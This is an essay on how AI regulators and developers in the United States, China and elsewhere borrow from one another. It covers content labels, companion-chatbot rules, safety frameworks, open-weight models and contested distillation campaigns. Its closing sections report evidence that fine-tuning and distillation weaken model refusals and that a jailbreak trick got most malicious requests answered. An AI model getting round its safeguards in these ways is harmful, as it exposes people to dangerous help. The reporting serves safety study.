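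The finding that the United States and China cluster with no other country depends on which documents are compared and how they are sorted. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored 56 strategies on eight themes, including ethics, growth and public services. They grouped China with India and Japan, and the United States with Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh. An earlier analysis, *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, groups the United States with Britain and Ireland. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would have fallen elsewhere on their map.

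Even a stable cluster wouldn't prove that countries influenced one another. Russia and Ukraine share a topic in the conference paper, but it is hard to believe that either took its AI policy from the other. The EU's members resemble each other partly because the EU asked each of them to write a strategy in 2019, which is closer to instruction than to learning. Spain and Latin America may share a topic partly because they share a language. One of its distinguishing words is "axis", a translation of *ejes*, the headings under which Spanish-language plans list their goals.

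Comparing national strategies can also miss real influence. It would not have detected, for example, that a Chinese adviser brought up New York's directory while drafting a regulation. To find out whether regulators borrowed a rule, researchers have to trace the history of that rule.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Chinese regulators first required labels on some synthetic media in 2019, shortly after a face-swapping app called Zao caused a public outcry. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report on AI-generated content, a substantial part of which described American and European bills against deepfakes. The institute warned against hasty regulation and proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology. The CAC used that name in its 2022 rule, which requires a digital watermark in all generated content and a visible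 label where content might mislead people.

Sheehan found that the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. This shows that the drafters took at least the name from the report or from people who had read it. It is not known whether they also took anything from the foreign bills the report described.

The 2025 measures extended the duty. They require generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata, and platforms to check uploads for the hidden label. A national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day as the measures, 1 September 2025. Chinese experts celebrated this as a breakthrough, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

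In the EU, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The final Act also tells developers to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. China had required hidden marks since January 2023, before EU lawmakers settled on their rule, so they could have borrowed the idea from China. But European drafters also had closer sources in industry. American companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop watermarks, and an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft had already published a technical standard for recording where an image came from. Governments that consult the same engineers can write similar rules without copying each other.

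California offers better evidence of borrowing. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires visible and hidden disclosures, as the Chinese measures do, but legislators had already finished the text when the CAC published its draft, five days before Governor Newsom signed the act. A year later they postponed the law from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's transparency duties took effect. They very probably chose that date with Europe in mind.

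In February 2026, India joined the countries that require labels on AI-generated content. Its draft rules required labels to cover at least a tenth of an image, but India dropped this minimum from the final rules after companies objected.

Labelling therefore spread through several channels, though the evidence for most of them is circumstantial. Nobody seems to have waited for results before adopting it. Europe has yet to learn from China, but the China researcher Tom Abram suggested in an interview with the Swedish think tank ISDP, *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), that the EU could draw on both China's labelling rules and its algorithm registry.

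### Companion chatbots

Concern about companion chatbots spread from the United States to China. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Character.ai and Google, alleging that he had become attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. China had seen no case with comparable publicity, but Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite this one. They credit that attention with leading a Chinese standards body to include dependence on human-like AI in its list of risks in September 2025. The CAC published draft rules in December.

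By then New York's law on AI companions was in force, and Newsom had signed California's, SB 243. Like SB 243, China's draft requires providers to tell users they are talking to a machine, remind them to take breaks and direct people at risk of self-harm to help. Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", since Chinese experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. They infer this from the timing and from Chinese experts' usual practice, and offer no drafting record to support it.

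The differences between the Chinese and American rules weaken the inference. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compared the Chinese draft with the two American laws and followed SB 243 through its committees. The first version of the Californian bill would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from giving children rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines. Legislators removed the clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. They also removed mandatory outside audits, which business groups had opposed. The Chinese draft, by contrast, forbade providers to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. China has restricted children's gaming for years, so its drafters had a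 domestic model.

Xin's article shows how closely Chinese scholars read American committee reports. But it cites web pages consulted in February 2026, so it can't have influenced the December draft.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, with several changes:

- The draft required a user's separate consent before a provider could train an AI model on any of their conversations. The final text limits this to sensitive personal information, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).
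- The draft let children use companionship services if a guardian agreed. The final text bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18.
- A ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users disappeared.
- Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are now exempt.

Foreign results can't explain these changes, because SB 243 had been in force for barely three months. Competition better explains the first change. Nearly all Chinese AI companies train on user conversations, and Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften or remove the clause.

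When the measures took effect in July, the two largest Chinese AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the custom characters that their users had created. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that some people mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Smaller apps carried on, so users may simply move to services that take the rules less seriously. Other governments can learn from this evidence, which suggests that a vague ban on emotional dependence can make large companies remove whole features while doing little about small ones.

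Commentators on both sides have begun to use such comparisons. Just Security recommends that the United States regulate emotional dependence among adults as well as children, without copying China's system. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services"), draw on foreign experience to suggest improvements to the Chinese measures, such as considering users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection.

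Within the United States, the idea that California dropped has reappeared in Oregon and Washington. Their laws, both effective from January 2027, restrict reward loops for minors, as well as messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned when the user tries to leave. The drafters may have read California's first version, or they may equally have read the research, since a Harvard Business School study described the same guilt-inducing farewells in 2025.

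### Safety frameworks for frontier models

For frontier models, governments borrowed from companies. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which committed it to stronger safeguards as its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

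The EU then turned the practice into a way of complying with the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also provides for a code of practice explaining how, and requires the officials in charge to take "international approaches" into account. The July 2025 code, which Meta refused to sign, commits signatories to write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents.

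California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks, is a documented case of borrowing. The legislature stated in the law that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. Senator Wiener added the requirement to his bill in July 2025 and credited a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing the earlier bill, SB 1047. New York followed, and Governor Kathy Hochul said her state's law built on California's.

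A direct link between the EU's code and SB 53 is less certain. Wiener announced his amendments one day before the code appeared, although drafts had been public for months. The California law's computing threshold suggests an American source. It covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵, which Chun and colleagues report was a compromise between lawmakers who wanted 10²⁴ and others who wanted 10²⁶.

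This was partly learning and partly emulation. Legislators could see that companies wrote frameworks and still released products, so they had evidence that the duty was manageable. They had no evidence that a framework had ever prevented a catastrophe, and accepted the leading companies' claims that frameworks were effective.

Regulators also changed the company policies they borrowed. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. California still lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it can fine them for breaking their published promises. In the EU, the AI Office can judge whether a company's framework is good enough.

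### Similar words, different purposes

Similar rules can serve different ends, so these cases may not show that regulators learn much from one another. China requires the hidden label on a generated image to identify the service that made it and include a reference number for the content. Users may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who they are for at least six months. California's law, by contrast, forbids tools that detect hidden labels from revealing a user's personal information.

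In the ISDP interview, Abram says that China regulates AI mainly to maintain social stability and the Party's control over information. The EU tries to protect people from intrusion, including by the state, whereas China gives the state more power so that it can protect society. The companion measures fit this description because, besides preventing addiction, they prohibit chatbots from producing "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects.

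These differences limit what one country can learn from another's results. If fewer rumours circulated in China after labelling began, Chinese regulators might call that a success, but EU regulators would need to know which rumours had become less common. Narrower findings are easier to apply elsewhere, because whether a watermark survives a screenshot or people notice a small label doesn't depend on the political system.

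A copied rule may also fail without the institutions that support it at home. China's companion measures rely on real-name app registration, and even with it children get around the age checks by using an adult's phone number. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is too little to deter the owner of Doubao. Companies obey because regulators can suspend a service and app stores must refuse apps that haven't filed a safety assessment. If a country copied the text and the fines but not these powers, large companies could afford to ignore the rule.

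SB 243 depends just as much on the legal system around it. It lets people who have suffered actual harm sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, which deters companies only where lawyers take such cases and courts are independent. Chinese rules copied in the United States would have to comply with the American constitution. Xin points out that American courts have treated computer code as speech and a platform's selection of content as protected editorial judgement. A court in California might therefore strike down a ban like China's on "excessively catering to users".

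## How AI developers learn from one another across borders

Engineering spreads between countries more easily than law because a training method that works in Hangzhou also works in California. Chinese and American developers of large language models constantly use each other's work.

AI developers learn from their counterparts abroad in four ways. They read each other's papers and build on each other's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They train their own models on the answers of foreign ones, a practice called distillation. They also hire people who have worked abroad. Each of these makes it harder for a leader to stop others from catching up.

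### Published methods

A paper passes on knowledge of how to build something. Its readers still need data, chips and engineers of their own.

Mixture-of-experts designs have gone from the United States to China and back. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google demonstrated this on a large scale in 2017. In January 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published a version with more and smaller experts, plus shared experts that process every token. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token.

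One version of Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, sends each token to a shared expert and to one of 128 others. The design resembles DeepSeek's but may not have been borrowed from it, since Microsoft researchers had tried a similar arrangement in 2022, and DeepSeek's own paper credits them. NVIDIA's December 2025 technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano is better evidence of borrowing, because it cites DeepSeek for both the model's small experts and its way of spreading work evenly among them.

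A method for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer reinforces the attempts that score well, made a similar round trip. OpenAI's popular 2017 method used a second network to predict how well an attempt would score. In 2024 DeepSeek dropped the second network and compared each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at drafting a contract score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the best attempt has an advantage of 1.34 and the worst −1.34. Training then raises the probability of the best attempt and lowers that of the worst.

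In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team adapted the method to weigh whole answers instead of single tokens, which made it more stable for mixture-of-experts models. A year later Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes software for lawyers, used Alibaba's version to train a model for legal work.

Sometimes a method reaches developers in another country as part of a finished model. Attention is the part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens to produce the next one. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much computation. In 2019, OpenAI researchers published ways to skip most of these comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention, released in September 2025, uses a scoring step that takes little computation to pick the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, about 2 percent of a 100,000-token text. Another Chinese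 developer, Z.ai, built DeepSeek's technique into its GLM-5 model, and Harvey has since trained GLM-5.2 to review documents. Unless Z.ai removed the technique from the later version, Harvey got it without having to implement it.

Citations are the usual measure of how much AI developers learn from one another across borders. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a study that puts China ahead in publications and citations. But a citation doesn't prove that anyone used the method, and companies that don't publish their work leave no citations to count. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, and other leading American developers also disclose little. These companies can read everything DeepSeek publishes, but outsiders can't tell how much of it they use. Citation counts therefore probably understate what American companies learn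 from China.

### Open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets its capabilities without having to repeat the training. At first, Chinese developers used American models this way. Some of the smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, were Meta's Llama models with further training. The better-known cases now are of American developers using Chinese models.

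In early 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to the German broadcaster DW. By late August the legal AI company Harvey had built its first in-house model, Tenet, on K3.

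Harvey gave K3 about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each came with a client's documents, a short request from an imaginary partner at the firm, and a list of points that good work had to cover. Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, graded K3's attempts. Training took two months on about 150 NVIDIA chips, far less than it takes to train a frontier model from scratch.

On Harvey's own benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as K3. The difference was nine percentage points, so K3 must have completed about a tenth of the tasks and Tenet about a fifth. A task counted as completed only if the work met all of its roughly 50 criteria. Harvey also reports that its trained version of GLM-5.2 extracts information from documents better than the strongest alternatives, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

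The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, which had previously relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article describes Harvey's in-house model, Tenet, as already being used for privileged client work, but Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and says the company is still working to bring the research into its products. In Chinese state media, Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, treats Harvey's move to Kimi K3 as a sign of a wider shift.

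A few well-known products can't show how wide the shift is, and nobody counts all AI use. The available figures measure different things:

- **Downloads.** Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Over a year, Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. But one download can serve a million users or none, and automated systems may download the same model again and again.
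- **Tokens.** OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many different models, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of weekly tokens over a year and came close to 30 percent in some weeks. This leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and every company that runs a model on its own servers.
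- **Start-ups.** Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of start-ups using open models used Chinese ones. Many people took this to mean 80 percent of all start-ups. Casado put the share using open models at only 20 to 30 percent, so the Chinese share of the total would be 16 to 24 percent. This was one investor's impression of the companies that pitched to him.

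All three figures predate K3, and the first two are global. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that Chinese open models now account for most of the world's AI workloads. But the page he links to is not a primary count, and none of the figures above comes near a majority. The safer claim is that American developers use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that closed American models still handled most of the measurable traffic at the end of 2025.

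This kind of learning depends on companies continuing to release their best models, and on the terms they set. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that K3's licence requires some users to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, although it can't take back the copies of K3 that people already have.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give the same answers. For each token in the teacher's answer, training raises the probability *q* that the student assigns to that token by reducing the loss, −ln *q*. The loss is 1.61 when *q* is 20 percent and 0.22 when it is 80 percent. Over many thousands of answers, the student comes to behave like the teacher on similar questions. It never receives the teacher's parameters, and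 it learns little about skills the questions didn't cover.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some also let customers do this, and the American security think tank CNAS (2026) gives OpenAI's distillation tools as an example. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and in 2025 NVIDIA trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on R1's answers. So distillation also happens from China to the United States, with the Chinese developer's permission.

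The dispute is about distillation without permission. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides them up as follows:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
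|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than one percent of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

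Sixteen million exchanges are very little text compared with what a model first learns from. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and if an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges come to about 0.2 percent of that. But developers teach skills such as using tools largely in later stages of training, with far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such stage for R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times that number, so they could have made a large difference despite being a small part of the data.

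Anthropic used account and network data to attribute the campaigns, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the laboratories it accused and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. Fedasiuk, who accepts the accusations, still wants a federal body to verify such claims independently, because the evidence so far has come from the companies that say they are victims.

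The American government soon repeated the accusation. In a memorandum of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that he promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

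In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had carried out the largest distillation campaign it had found. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, while defending open-weight models in general (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies that they said had distilled American models since late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

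Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry. In September the Ministry of Commerce described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). O'Brien's account of the April dispute includes statements from the embassy and the Foreign Ministry but none from the three laboratories.

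DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation that it had distilled OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it had collected contained some. That reply came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address it.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a November review by Reuters of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having another OpenAI model translate them, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, the food-delivery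 company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate teams of AI agents. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not answer Reuters' requests for comment.

A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

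These documents are persuasive because the researchers wrote them themselves. They show that Chinese companies and universities train on the outputs of American models and don't consider it shameful. But using 5,000 answers in a published paper is very different from conducting millions of exchanges through false accounts, so the documents don't confirm the most serious charges. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

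Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own changes to reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, but adds that Anthropic's figures do not measure the practice across China.

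To settle how much the accused laboratories gained from Claude's answers, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with those answers and once without them. Only the laboratories have the data to do that. Until then, the number of exchanges is stronger evidence of how much they wanted the answers than of how much they gained.

The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could end up waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copy. American companies can try to block unauthorised distillation, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding it among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

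### Researchers who move

Researchers who move between countries take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese company Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. American laboratories depend heavily on people who moved the other way. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

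This exchange seems to be shrinking. The study that the Washington Examiner quotes found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. However, that figure covers arrivals from all countries and does not count departures. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

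China also depends less on people returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had only ever studied and worked in China. Foreign knowledge must have reached those who had stayed in China mostly through papers and models.

American visa rules limit movement, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The law also limits what people may take with them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Career data records where people went but doesn't show what they passed on, so it can't distinguish such a case from an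 ordinary change of job.

### Mutual learning or free-riding

Hsiao (2026) argues in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that US and Chinese labs borrow from each other. If so, "race" is a poor description, since one runner's progress doesn't make the others faster. China's Ministry of Commerce takes a similar view, calling distillation a common way for models to learn from one another.

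Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Chinese laboratories are free-riding. In his account, American companies spend billions to advance the frontier, while Chinese laboratories obtain part of the result through fraud and release models built with it for free. American companies then lose customers who care about price, which leaves them less money for the next advance. Fedasiuk compares this to what Chinese industrial policy did in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. He would punish laboratories for the fraud but keep distillation itself legal, and would have companies disclose when they build on Chinese models. He also wants competitive American open-weight models, because he thinks developers have good reasons to choose Chinese ones, which are free, easy to adapt and cheap to run. A Just Security article calls for escalating sanctions, arguing that companies'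 own defences can't make copying unprofitable.

Both accounts are partly right, because the word "distillation" covers transfers that differ in whether the developer agreed to them and in whether the recipient learned how to do something or copied the finished ability.

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning a method** | NVIDIA uses DeepSeek's published way of balancing experts | An engineer takes trade secrets to a rival |
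| **Copying a capability** | Harvey builds on Kimi K3, and NVIDIA trains on R1's answers | A laboratory trains on Claude's answers through false accounts |

The free-riding argument, which Fedasiuk makes about copied capabilities, applies to transfers without consent. The mutual-learning argument rests mostly on transfers with consent, so examples that support one argument don't refute the other. Harvey's use of K3 doesn't excuse false accounts, and they are no reason to think that NVIDIA did anything wrong by reading DeepSeek's papers.

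Consent is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, so the researchers in Shanghai may have broken a contract when they trained Qwen on o1's answers, though they published what they did. Fedasiuk says breaching terms is usually a civil matter, while using deception to gain access may be grounds for prosecution. He doubts that either should be called "intellectual property theft", because American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author, and he prefers to apply trade secret law.

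American developers' own record on consent is mixed. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had used for training. Fedasiuk replies that an American court was able to hear that case, whereas no court can make Moonshot pay Anthropic. This is a fair point about remedies, but it doesn't answer the complaint that American companies object to being treated as they treated authors.

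Whether copying discourages investment depends largely on how soon the copy arrives. Suppose a frontier model costs 100 to develop and earns 12.5 a month for a year, or 150 in total, if no rival matches it. Once a cheap copy appears, monthly revenue halves. If the copy arrives after *x* months, total revenue is 12.5*x* + 6.25(12 − *x*), which covers the cost only if *x* is at least 4. If the developer has used Chinese methods to cut its costs to 87.5, it can break even when the copy arrives after only two months. Free-riding by rivals therefore reduces the developer's profit, while learning from them increases it. These figures are illustrative because nobody has published the real ones.

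The calculation also leaves out the differing interests of American companies. Anthropic loses when somebody copies Claude, while Harvey and its customers gain from a cheap Chinese model. Policymakers who count only the loss or only the gain will misjudge the national interest.

Critics of tighter barriers add that the barriers may backfire. According to a reply in Lawfare to Fedasiuk and the supporters of sanctions, export controls that make chips scarce also make Chinese companies more dependent on the state for resources. This gives the companies more reason to follow the state's priorities, which include acquiring foreign capabilities. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that laboratories would copy less if chips were plentiful, since copying answers saves money even for rich laboratories. According to a separate critique published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the dispute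 is a way for Washington to extend its domestic agenda into diplomacy abroad.

The companies are still rivals. A laboratory that moves half its traffic to a competitor's new model within a day is plainly trying to catch up. But one company's advance also helps the others, so its lead lasts only until they learn from it.

### Whether safeguards travel too

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. Kratsios claims in his memorandum that distillation also lets foreign actors deliberately remove security protocols, according to *Distillation AI Systems*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

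The way distillation works gives some support to the weaker claim. Part of Claude's protection is outside the model, in filters and in staff who watch for misuse, and a student model can't learn these from Claude's answers. It could learn to refuse if it saw enough refusals, but a developer who asks only about coding will collect hardly any.

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs is unlikely to pick up the teacher's caution by accident. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, as Claude and Kimi do.

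There is little direct evidence that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, weakens safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models with openly malicious requests and a common trick for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American models with 8 percent. This doesn't show that distillation caused the gap, because DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training, which would have left its safeguards weak with or without American data.

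An open-weight model's trained refusals come with it, but they are easily weakened. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. A company that adapts K3 for legal work should therefore test its safeguards again, whatever Moonshot did beforehand.

Safety methods spread as easily as other methods, though developers don't always adopt them for safety. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a technique for making models harmless in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek's report on V3 cites the technique as a way to improve answers to open-ended questions where no simple test can separate good answers from bad ones.

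Developers that borrow a capability also replace the values that come with it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write evasive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

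## Would strict rules cost a country its lead?

Many American politicians accept that China is close behind in AI and conclude that strict rules would put the American lead at risk. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) collects examples of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

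Opponents of strict rules argue that, under such rules at home, America would lose ground to China that it might never regain. Rules add expense and slow developers down, they say, and China won't accept the same limits. They expect whoever leads in AI to have the stronger economy and army, so they want America to win first and write the rules later, from a position of strength.

Companies made the same case when the government asked for advice on the plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a patchwork of state laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also asked for fewer barriers to deployment, but wanted the government to get better at testing powerful AI models for security risks.

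Chinese leaders talk about AI in similar terms. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also warned of unprecedented risks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. China softened its 2023 generative AI measures before finalizing them, which fits that view. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

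The Chinese version differs in two ways. First, officials complain mostly about other countries' restrictions and much less about their own. China's ambassador to the United Nations, for example, accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing everybody else's technological development. Second, Chinese policy isn't clearly aimed at the same goal. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, doesn't mention human-level or superhuman AI at all. The plan focuses on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices.

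### What companies have used the argument for

American technology companies were warning about China years before ChatGPT, often to oppose rules that had little to do with AI safety. At a congressional hearing in 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included the line that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, follows the argument through later disputes. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, argued in a paper that antitrust bills endangered national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China as a reason to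 worry about a federal privacy bill.

During the fight over SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, but the AI Now Institute notes that he was lobbying against even a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

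Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic gives it as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, and used competition with China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. A company that uses the race to justify everything it asks for probably wanted those things for other reasons.

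The argument could still be true. A company that would have to obey a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost, but it also knows more about that cost than most people. China has set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. The companies' motives are a good reason to look for evidence beyond their word.

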